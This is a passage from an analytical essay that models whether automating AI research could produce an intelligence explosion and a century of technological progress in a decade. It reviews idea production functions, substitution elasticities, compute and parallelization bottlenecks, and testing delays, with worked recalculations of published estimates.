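Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio at about 1, on the threshold. They take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year while research inputs, mainly people and computing power for experiments, also roughly tripled. The calculation is rough, and the ratio could be from about 0.3 to 3.3 if algorithms improved between 1.5-fold and 10-fold a year and inputs grew between 2-fold and 3.3-fold.

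Other writers think acceleration is somewhat more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the loop a roughly even chance of accelerating, and cite studies of several kinds of software which suggest that doubling research effort generally more than doubles performance. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson (2025) consider acceleration more likely than not once AI has fully automated the work. The two judgements shouldn't count as independent, because MacAskill contributed to both.

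More careful arithmetic won't fix the problems with the data. Algorithmic progress is usually calculated as the improvement that computing power doesn't explain, much as economists calculate TFP. Estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024 are uncertain, and staff counts include people who do no research. The ratio also comes from years in which training compute was growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme possibility in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. If T is fixed, better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and capability can't exceed T². If reality is at all like this, past data overstate how strong a feedback loop running on software alone would be.

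Even an exact ratio wouldn't determine how fast research labour grows. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25 the ratio is again 1.2, but each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before, rather than 93 per cent.

The derivation also assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true. Cunningham and colleagues study the present mixture of people and machines, measuring AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that the loop sustains its own acceleration if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent, based on engineers' reports of their own speed-up, which they think are too high. They conclude that the loop is still too weak but probably getting stronger.

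### Short spurts and long cycles

An accelerating loop might run only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training has two necessary parts, only one of which AI can speed up. If the parts cost the same at the start, making one almost free halves the total cost, and further improvements to that part save almost nothing. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster, and less with inventing new model designs. AI research could then speed up sharply for a while without making the resulting systems any better at the research that a spacecraft or a mine requires.

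The equation above leaves out the time each round of improvement takes. Developers have to design and train a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If it can never fall below, say, three months, a decade contains at most 40 rounds, each with a finite gain, so capability cannot become infinite. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each round may bring more doublings than the last. Ord shows that infinite growth by a finite date would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero, and he thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could make the rounds arbitrarily short.

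*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also identifies the length of the development cycle as a limit once research is moving fast. In its model, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, no particular level of AI ability guarantees that the feedback becomes self-amplifying. Laboratories that share improvements can form a self-amplifying system in the model even when none of them could sustain one alone. A test of one company's feedback could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

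### Software, chips and the wider economy

So far the chips have been fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) lets them grow as well. It models an economy with several linked research sectors, including AI software and computer hardware. Better software helps design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, so progress in each sector makes research in the other more productive. This technological loop operates alongside an economic loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra income pays for more chips and more research.

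Two loops can accelerate together when neither would alone. Let X stand for software and Z for chips, and suppose, with invented exponents, that

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = X^{0.7}Z^{0.4}, \qquad \frac{dZ}{dt} = Z^{0.7}X^{0.4}$$

If Z never changed, X would grow more slowly than exponentially, because 0.7 is less than 1. If the two start equal, they stay equal, and each grows according to X^1.1, so growth accelerates. In the general model, a matrix holds the exponents for every pair of sectors. Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly all the loops together amplify growth, is above 1. Here it is 1.1. This condition means that, together, the loops must be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

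*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because returns to research have diminished much less in chips than in other sectors. In their most striking simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work elsewhere, and within six years the economy reaches a singularity, a date at which the equations give infinite output.

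The result depends heavily on how the model combines human and machine work. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function, the form of the TFP equation in the first section:

$$Y = M^{a}H^{1-a}$$

Here M is the work that machines do, H is the work that people do, and a is the share of tasks that AI has automated. With a = 0.13, a thousandfold increase in M multiplies output by about 2.5 even if H stays the same. Each further thousandfold increase does the same, without limit. The gains would tail off in an economy where machines cannot make up for a shortage of human work. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important and say that the six-year calibration leaves them out. They also show that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, which leaves open how quickly it can do so.

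The simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated from the start, so it doesn't contradict the estimate, from another paper Halperin co-wrote, that today's loop is too weak. The rates at which research gets harder come from past data and have to hold far beyond the conditions in which economists measured them. Davidson and colleagues also say that just above the threshold, the singularity may be many decades away. The simulation gives good reason to think that a software loop too weak to accelerate on its own could do so with help from chips and investment, but its six-year date deserves much less confidence.

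### How far the loops could go

Any of these loops would eventually reach physical limits. Hadshar and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought estimate how much each could add to effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency). The right-hand column below converts their figures into doublings.

| Source of growth | Possible increase in effective compute | Doublings |
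|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10 trillion-fold | 43 |
| Better chip technology | a further 1 million-fold | 20 |
| More chip production | a further 100,000-fold | 17 |
| Chip production using all the Sun's energy | a further 1 billion-fold | 30 |

They distinguish three types of intelligence explosion by the feedback loops each needs. A software intelligence explosion needs only AI to improve AI software. An AI-technology intelligence explosion also needs AI to design better chips, and a full-stack intelligence explosion needs AI and robots to build them too. The software explosion would probably come first, because training a model takes less time than building a chip factory. If software progress stalled, the slower loops could still speed it up, and the authors think it very likely that progress would eventually accelerate with all three loops together.

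A distant limit makes little difference if the loop slows down on the way. In the worked example above, the 43 doublings of software take about seven years when β is 0.5 and about 400 years when it is 0.75.

The software limit is also very uncertain. OscarD, a reader commenting on the paper, points out that the estimates for software and chip technology are highly speculative, while the one for chip production is well grounded because we know how much energy the Sun gives off. The human brain offers some support for large software gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that a person's learning up to adulthood takes about 10^24 calculations. If a model needed 10^29 to become equally capable, the brain would be 100,000 times as efficient. Matching the brain's efficiency would account for only five of the thirteen factors of ten, and the other eight would require ways of learning far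 better than the brain's.

The last billionfold increase requires collecting nearly all of the Sun's light, which only an enormous industry in space could do. At that stage the growth of AI labour would depend on expansion into space, so that growth can't make the expansion possible. The first factories in space would have to rely on the research effort available on Earth.

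## From research effort to technological progress

Ten times as much research does not bring ten times as much technology. To connect the two, economists use an idea production function, an equation that gives the speed of technological advance for a given research effort and a given level of technology. The usual form comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. As *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) explains, it first described total factor productivity (TFP), and economists have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse use it for the whole economy in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*:

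$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

This has the same form as the software equation in the previous section, but A is now TFP, S is the research effort of people and AI systems in every field, and α is the constant that sets the pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ to be 0.75 and β to be 2.4.

As with software, λ reflects duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes", and β reflects the growing difficulty of finding ideas, or "fishing out". With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast. With β at 2.4, once the level of technology has doubled, the same number of researchers produces less than a fifth of the previous growth rate.

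If research effort grows at a steady rate g_S, the growth rate of technology settles at

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_S$$

Human research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year, which gives the normal pace of TFP growth, 1.25 per cent.

### Where the values come from

Both values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper calculates research productivity by dividing the growth that research produces by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers. If ideas stayed equally easy to find, research productivity would remain constant.

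Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell almost everywhere they looked. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. They found similar declines in the productivity of research on raising crop yields and on saving years of life from cancer and heart disease. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, so research effort had to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

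Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology gives β. Bloom and colleagues get 3.1 if researchers never duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.75, duplication explains part of the decline and β drops to 2.4. The data can't easily separate duplication from ideas getting harder to find, so 0.75 is an assumption.

This value of λ may also be too low for AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grew. Copies of an AI model don't get worse as their number rises, so λ could be closer to 1 for them.

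### Doubts about the study

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues' main complaint in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* is that nobody knows what counts as one idea. If each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, research productivity fell 18-fold. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the same data imply that productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues used percentages for chips and crops but years of life for medicine. They acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also questions the use of exponential growth as the benchmark.

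This is a good objection to the title, but it has little force against the equation, which describes percentage growth regardless of how many ideas produced it. A second objection matters more for forecasting. Guzey and colleagues point out that US TFP rose by a similar amount each year from 1950 to 2014, so its percentage growth slowed. If that linear trend continued, a "normal" century would multiply today's TFP by about 2.25 instead of 3.5. The number of years' worth of progress in a given rise in TFP therefore depends on whether one assumes linear or exponential growth.

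Guzey and colleagues also show that a few assumptions can overturn the result for chips. Bloom and colleagues' own narrower count of researchers reduces the 18-fold rise to eightfold. Further adjustments for other uses of semiconductors, less talented recruits and more bureaucratic companies could turn the rise into a halving. But Guzey and colleagues chose these further adjustments to make a point, and they still think it implausible that doubling the number of transistors took no more researchers in 2014 than in 1971. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund found falling research productivity outside the United States too.

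The most recent challenge accepts that growth has become harder to achieve but disputes the reason. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that American firms now get more patents, on average, from each unit of research input. Firms whose patenting grows faster still tend to have faster productivity growth, but average growth has declined after accounting for patenting. Asterisk magazine similarly suggests that ideas may just be harder to sell. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since companies can file more patents without inventing more. But if Fort and colleagues are right, a vast supply of AI researchers could produce inventions faster than firms put them to use. The equation would then be a poor guide to what extra thinking alone can do, because it treats any obstacle between an invention and its use as a shortage of ideas.

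### A century in a decade, recalculated

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, research effort grows fivefold a year for the ten years after human parity. They solve the equation numerically and report that technology rises about 50-fold, which would take over 300 years at the normal pace.

The equation also has an exact solution. Set A and S to 1 at the start, so that α is 0.0125, the normal growth rate. Multiplying both sides by βA^β turns the left-hand side into the rate of change of A^β, so after T years

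$$A^{\beta} = 1 + \alpha\beta\int_0^T S^{\lambda}\,dt$$

With S = 5^t, the integral over ten years is about 145,000. Multiplying it by αβ, which is 0.03, and adding 1 gives about 4,340. Technology is the 2.4th root of that number, or about 33. At 1.25 per cent a year, a 33-fold rise would take about 280 years.

The published 50-fold figure is therefore too high for these inputs. It probably comes from calculating in one-year steps, which gives about 49-fold if each year's effort is set at its year-end level. The conclusion still holds after the correction, because 280 years is far more than a century.

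The threshold needs a larger correction. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise 600-fold or more, and elsewhere about 1,000-fold. The lower figure assumes that effort jumps about 21.5-fold at the start and then grows by 40 per cent a year. In the exact solution, that path gives only about 90 years of progress. Doubling effort every year, which is a rise of about 1,000-fold over the decade, gives about 82. If effort grows at a steady rate, it must rise about 2,700-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. The conservative case is still more than 3,000 times this threshold.

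The table below gives the exact solution for several growth rates.

| Growth of research effort per year | Growth over ten years | Rise in technology | Years of progress at the normal pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 1.5-fold | 1.13-fold | 10 |
| 2.2-fold | 2,700-fold | 3.5-fold | 100 |
| 3-fold | 59,000-fold | 7.8-fold | 165 |
| 5-fold | 10 million-fold | 33-fold | 280 |
| 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold | about 3,800-fold | 660 |

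Diminishing returns are severe. The last row has ten million times as much research effort at the end of the decade as the row above it, but only 380 more years of progress. For the same reason, the result does not depend much on the exact growth of AI labour. Even threefold growth, the slower variant of the conservative case in the previous section, gives well over a century of progress.

Most of the progress comes late. At fivefold growth, the first two years bring less than eight years' worth of progress, and the full century's worth is complete after about five and a half years. By the end of the decade, technology is growing by about 65 per cent a year. A government tracking total factor productivity would get little warning from the early figures.

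The choice between Bloom and colleagues' two pairs of values makes little difference either. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, technology rises about 54-fold, or 320 years' worth of progress. Both pairs fit the past about equally well because steady growth depends on the ratio of λ to β, which is nearly the same in each pair.

The shape of the equation is a bigger worry. Research effort rose roughly 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, and the conservative case applies the same exponents to a ten-million-fold rise. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative in which growth depends on the logarithm of research effort, as it might if most of the remaining work had to happen in sequence. With ten million times as much effort and no fishing out, technology then grows about 13 times as fast as normal, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade no longer seems clear.

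With fivefold growth in effort, technology reaches 13 times the normal pace only at the end of the decade. The average is about seven times the normal pace, so the decade brings about 70 years of progress. With 25-fold growth, the same formula gives about 130 years. Fishing out would reduce both figures. The claim would therefore hold despite errors in the arithmetic, or even quite large errors in the growth of AI labour, but it could fail if crowding gets much worse at scales nobody has observed.

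Research done by AI might also differ in kind from the human research it replaces. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models research as the combination of existing ideas, which can be close together or far apart. In its simulation, researchers combine ideas that are closer together as AI takes over more tasks. Knowledge can still grow faster, because AI makes ideas easier to combine and changes the amount of research firms do. Beyond a certain level of automation, however, these gains no longer make up for the shorter distances, and further automation slows growth. The simulation shows that this could happen under one set of assumptions, but it does not measure how AI systems actually choose ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse, by contrast, expect AI systems to be better than people at applying insights from one field to another, because one system could be an expert in many fields.

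### Why research across the economy cannot speed itself up

The software feedback loop in the previous section accelerates if λ is larger than β. For the economy as a whole, β is more than three times λ, so the corresponding loop is far too weak to accelerate.

Suppose that the numbers of chips, machines and people stay fixed, and that better technology raises research effort, S, in proportion to the level of technology, A. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(0.75−2.4), or A^(−1.65), so each doubling of technology takes about three times as long as the one before. If growth starts at 1.25 per cent a year, the first doubling takes about 104 years and the second about 325.

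In steady growth, research effort must double about 3.2 times, a ninefold increase, for technology to double once. With fixed inputs, better technology can't raise research effort that much by itself. Achieving a century of technological progress in a decade therefore depends on AI labour continuing to grow for other reasons, as companies install more chips and improve AI software, where ideas may be getting harder to find much more slowly than in technology overall. If AI labour stopped growing halfway through the decade, technology would keep advancing for a while, but at a falling rate.

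The result changes if the economy can reinvest what it produces. In Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, AI can do human work, so extra output can pay for more of every input, including research. They write output as

$$Y = A K^{\kappa}$$

where K is capital, including the computers that run AI workers, and κ measures how much output rises when capital does. (They call the exponent β, which would be confusing here.) Growth accelerates if

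$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} + \kappa > 1$$

By Bloom and colleagues' estimates, doubling all inputs produces about 0.32 doublings of technology, and the added capital itself produces another κ doublings of output. The total exceeds one doubling if κ is above about 0.68. Economists often suppose that κ would be close to 1, since a second identical set of factories and AI workers should produce as much as the first. In that case, the economy could accelerate even though research with fixed inputs could not.

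Erdil and Besiroglu argue that models of this kind also explain much of economic history, including why growth sped up when better technology allowed larger populations and slowed when population growth slowed. They consider this moderately strong evidence, and they estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

Jones has derived a related condition for partial automation. In one model, he is quoted in Cold Takes as saying, a singularity occurs if the share of research tasks that machines perform rises to the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Here too, machines can do more of the research only because the economy can build more of them.

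### What a century of progress would contain

The paper's summary for Forethought presents a thought experiment in which every scientific, intellectual and technological development expected by 2125 arrives within ten years. Its list for the previous century includes penicillin, jet aircraft, the atomic bomb and the internet, along with Gödel's theorems and the spread of human rights. The equation gives only a rise in TFP, so any list of developments to go with that rise has to come from another source.

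TFP is an unreliable measure of invention, as Guzey and colleagues show with Bloom and colleagues' own data. Between 1973 and 1982, US TFP fell by about 2 per cent. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16 per cent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Recessions lower TFP even when no technology is lost. TFP hardly counts free products, and some inventions can lower measured output, as when readers use Wikipedia instead of buying encyclopaedias. Italy had lower TFP in 2019 than in 1970, although Italians were using far better technology.

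National figures like Italy's are weaker evidence than the American ones, because a country can adopt the world's inventions and still organise its economy badly. Even so, a century's worth of invention could produce less than a century's worth of TFP growth. If TFP misses much of what people invent, a 3.5-fold rise in TFP could also accompany more invention than one would infer from that figure.

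Particular inventions are even harder to infer from TFP, because it weights each industry by its size. If every industry keeps a fixed share of total spending and rockets account for 0.1 per cent, making the rocket industry a thousand times as productive raises the economy's TFP by only about 0.7 per cent. Fixed shares are a simplification. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that rapid improvement can shrink an industry's share of the economy, as happened when agriculture became so productive that it now makes up less than 1 per cent of US output.

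A large enough rise in TFP would be evidence that physical technology had improved. If industries with 30 per cent of spending made all the progress, they would have to become about 63 times as productive to deliver a century's worth. That is conceivable for work done mostly on computers. To deliver the 33-fold rise of the conservative case, they would have to become more than 100,000 times as productive, so it is much more likely that factories, mines and power stations would have improved as well. Such improvements would help anyone trying to build in space. They would not imply a starship, because an economy can grow enormously without developing the engine a starship needs or a way to slow it down at its destination.

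Higher TFP also does not automatically make a starship affordable. If general technology improves 3.5-fold but starship-building does not, building the ship takes as much labour and capital as before. It would need the same share of the economy's resources unless the economy had also accumulated more capital. Someone would also have to want to pay for it. US TFP rose by 33 per cent between 1970 and 2019, but people last walked on the Moon in 1972.

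## What holds research back when thinking is cheap

The equations so far represent research effort as thinking alone, but most research also needs laboratories, test rigs and time to run experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these needs will make technology advance more slowly than their simple model predicts, though they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Whether they are right depends largely on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of equipment and time.

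### Experiments and equipment

Labour accounts for about 70 per cent of US research spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs, meaning equipment, materials and manual work, a weight of 0.3. They combine the two in the Cobb-Douglas form:

$$S = C^{0.7}P^{0.3}$$

Here S is effective research effort, C is thinking and P is physical inputs, and all three equal 1 at the start. In the conservative case, thinking grows ten million-fold in a decade. If physical inputs stay the same, effective effort rises by (10^7)^0.7, or about 80,000-fold. The idea production function from the previous section then gives about 170 years' worth of progress in the decade, compared with 280 when thinking was the only input.

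This form assumes that extra thinking always helps. Each doubling of C raises effective effort by 62 per cent, even if a billion researchers are already sharing one microscope. A more general formula lets the elasticity of substitution, σ, vary. This number measures how easily one input can replace another:

$$S = \left(0.7\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + 0.3\,P^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

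As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas form. At σ = 0.5 both inner exponents are −1, and the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{S} = \frac{0.7}{C} + \frac{0.3}{P}$$

With P fixed at 1, more thinking shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second at 0.3. Effective effort therefore can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times today's level. Ten times as much thinking raises it to 2.7 times, and a further millionfold increase adds only 0.6.

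The table below applies both steps of the calculation to other values of σ, with physical inputs fixed throughout.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effective effort after a ten million-fold rise in thinking | Years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 times today's | 18 |
| 0.8 | 105 times | 59 |
| 0.9 | 2,600 times | 109 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 80,000 times | 170 |
| 2 | 4.9 million times | 260 |

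A century of progress in a decade is thus possible with today's laboratories only if σ is close to 0.9 or higher. The value of σ therefore matters a great deal, unlike the exact growth of AI labour in the previous section.

The best evidence from many fields points to a low elasticity. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) cites estimates he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor made of how different people's contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. (This is not the Jones behind the idea production function.) The contributions were hard to substitute for one another in every field, and the median estimate corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5. This figure is only suggestive here, because equipment might combine with thinking more or less easily than researchers combine with one another.

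If AI made thinking almost free, research budgets could shift to laboratories, so physical inputs would also grow. Moving all the money to physical inputs would increase them 3.3-fold and raise the ceiling at σ = 0.5 from 3.3 to about 11, allowing about 30 years' worth of progress in the decade. For a century's worth, physical inputs would have to nearly double every year and end the decade about 600 times as large, which would probably take automated factories.

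MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to get much more out of each laboratory. When experiments are scarce and thinking is abundant, it makes sense to devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. AI systems could also re-examine existing data. People could run more experiments under AI direction at first, and robots could take over the manual work later, though they would still need instruments and materials. In the formula, all of this counts as a rise in P. If better design made every experiment ten times as informative, the ceiling would rise from 3.3 to 33, but it would stay there unless the experiments kept improving.

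In some fields, simulation can replace experiments altogether. The usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which has made predictions for more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments at their current rate would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. Jones uses AlphaFold as evidence for the opposite view, because a huge gain at this one task has not sped up drug design as a whole very much. Both are right about AlphaFold, but it also learned from structures that people had already worked out by experiment, so it shows how far simulation can extend good data, not that AI can simulate something nobody has measured.

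### Computing power as a limit on AI research

The main equipment in AI research is the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. This is a problem for the software feedback loop, because more efficient software can supply more artificial researchers, but they would all have to share the same chips for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that if σ is above 1, the loop accelerates when λ is larger than β, the condition given earlier. If σ is below 1, effective effort has a ceiling, and the loop can keep accelerating only if progress gets easier as software improves. But if progress did get easier in this way, a constant number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

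They estimated σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought much more of it per employee, as would be expected if the two replace each other easily. A 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a rise of about 2.6 per cent in computing power per employee, which implies a σ of about 2.6.

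The second model counts experiments near the size of the largest AI models instead of raw calculations. The largest models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though each calculation has become cheaper. By this measure, companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, which suggests they couldn't do without them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would bring no improvement.

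Neither estimate is strong evidence. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that comes from one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first model has better data, but taking the size of the largest models into account completely changed its result, which should not have happened if the model were right.

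The dispute therefore depends on how AI research is done. If researchers can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't affect whether the loop accelerates. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests.

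Computing power for experiments is only one possible shortage. Cunningham and colleagues also list the chips that run AI researchers, training compute, high-quality data, and human labour for the parts of research that AI can't do. On data, they cite the counter-argument that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of what they have.

### Dividing the work

A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many goods, because the new factories can do the same work as the old ones. But two research teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that standard growth models take too little account of this.

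Those models allow for duplicated work, but with λ at 0.75, each doubling of research effort still speeds progress by 68 per cent, however many researchers there already are. Trammell finds this implausible. He gives the example of trying to speed up production at a robot factory. Even if all of today's engineers joined the project, they couldn't make the factory twice as productive in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

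Trammell concludes that there is a limit to how much research effort today's tools can put to use at once. He calls the tools that set this limit "parallelization technology". They include anything that helps people or machines divide a problem, coordinate the parts and put the results together, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the tools for using them together. Three things could then happen after AI takes over research:

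- If these tools improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, the limit has no effect and the usual forecasts stand.
- If they improve more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, though more slowly.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

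Progress also depends on how high the limit is. Suppose that thinking grows fivefold a year, as in the conservative case, but that the world can never use more than a fixed multiple of today's research effort. If the limit is ten times today's effort, the idea production function gives about 31 years' worth of progress in a decade. A limit of 100 times gives about 70 years' worth, and one of 1,000 times about 120. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would take only about 400 times today's effort. A fixed limit could therefore rule out an endless explosion but still allow extremely fast progress.

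AI systems might raise the limit considerably. Large human projects suffer because communication overhead grows roughly with the square of the team's size, a rule that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces to the software engineer Fred Brooks. A team of ten people has 45 possible pairs, and a team of 1,000 has 499,500. Copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share their code and records directly, without years of training. Trammell thinks this could bring a large but one-time gain when machines replace human researchers. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers might eventually solve this by training AI researchers to think differently from one another.

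Better coordination doesn't help when one step has to wait for another. For example, each stage of training an AI model uses the result of the stage before. More chips allow more training runs at the same time, but finishing a single run sooner requires faster chips or some other technical advance.

Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how quickly the tools for dividing research improve, and he proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how far each group got in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The researchers could then improve the coordination software and see how much that size changed. The fixed time matters because in a longer test, progress would also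 slow as the problem got harder, which would be difficult to separate from the effect of crowding. The results would apply mainly to software, where an agent can test an idea without waiting for anyone to build something.

### Weak links

Computer scientists have long known that speeding up part of a job has limited value. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies their formula, Amdahl's law, to science. If AI makes a fraction f of the work K times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

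$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/K}$$

If AI does 40 per cent of the work 90 times as fast, the whole job goes only about 65 per cent faster. Even if that 40 per cent took no time, the job would go only 67 per cent faster.

Jones builds a fuller version of the model for research, in which a laboratory can move its budget to wherever it helps most. Machines take about a third of spending at the start. If they become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, and σ is 0.5, removing a third of the burden makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory then spends the money it has saved on the remaining tasks, which speeds progress by another factor of 1.5, making it 2.25 times as fast overall. If AI can improve only half of the machine tasks, because the others are done by telescopes, particle accelerators and buildings, progress is 1.44 times as fast.

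The result is very different when AI takes over tasks that people do now. The table gives the maximum speed-up in Jones's model when machines are infinitely good at the tasks they do.

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25 per cent | 4 times |
| 50 per cent | 9 times |
| 90 per cent | 225 times |

In this model, halving the share of tasks left to people quadruples the maximum speed-up. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the tasks people do today, however clever the AI is. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

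Jones offers two ways to judge how strong such bottlenecks are. The first is to ask how much damage a mistake does, because a task can hold everything back if failing at it ruins the whole project. The second is to look at past improvements. A computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet our understanding of economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence about machines that do one narrow task, but weaker evidence about AI systems that could do nearly all the thinking, because the other thinking tasks were what held economics back.

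The weak-link argument therefore leaves open what share of research AI will remain unable to do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the share of tasks that only people can do as shrinking by a fixed percentage each time technology improves by 1 per cent. If that share keeps falling towards zero, the weak links disappear. The share might fall quickly in fields such as pure mathematics. Experiments make up much of the work in drug development and particle physics, where Jones expects even superintelligence to bring only modest gains.

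MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that slow fields don't matter much, because fast ones can raise the average. Jones answers that the same problem reappears when the fields combine into an economy. Suppose half the economy becomes 1,000 times as productive and the other half doesn't improve. If each half keeps its share of spending, overall productivity rises about 32-fold. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, because spending shifts towards the half that hasn't improved. So a burst of progress in mathematics and software may do less for the economy than the simple average suggests.

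### Waiting

Some delays don't come from a shortage of people or equipment. A drug trial that follows patients for five years can't finish sooner, and a valve that has to last 20 years may fail in year 19, which a shorter test could miss. High-technology factories and power plants take about one to three years to build, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, not counting the time to get permits. At the fast extreme, Tesla's Shanghai factory took ten months.

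Institutions also add delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the US approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. Officials were trying to speed up the approval, but a key meeting still came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that fixed delays of a few years would postpone the century of progress without cancelling it. That is true if the projects don't depend on each other. If a thousand five-year trials start together, all their results could arrive after five years. But when each design depends on test results from the one before, the delays add up. An engine that takes two years to build and three to test can go through only two generations in a decade.

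Testing many designs at once is only a partial substitute. If the quality of new designs follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Running a thousand times as many tests therefore increases the winner's lead over the average by only about half. A second generation of designs could improve on the first winner, but it has to wait for the first round of test results.

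Engineers can speed up some tests by making the conditions harsher, such as by running a part hotter than normal so that it wears out sooner. This works when they know what causes the wear, and better theory and simulation would make it work more often. Testing 1,000 valves for a year mostly finds the faults that appear in the first year, so it can't replace testing one for 20 years.

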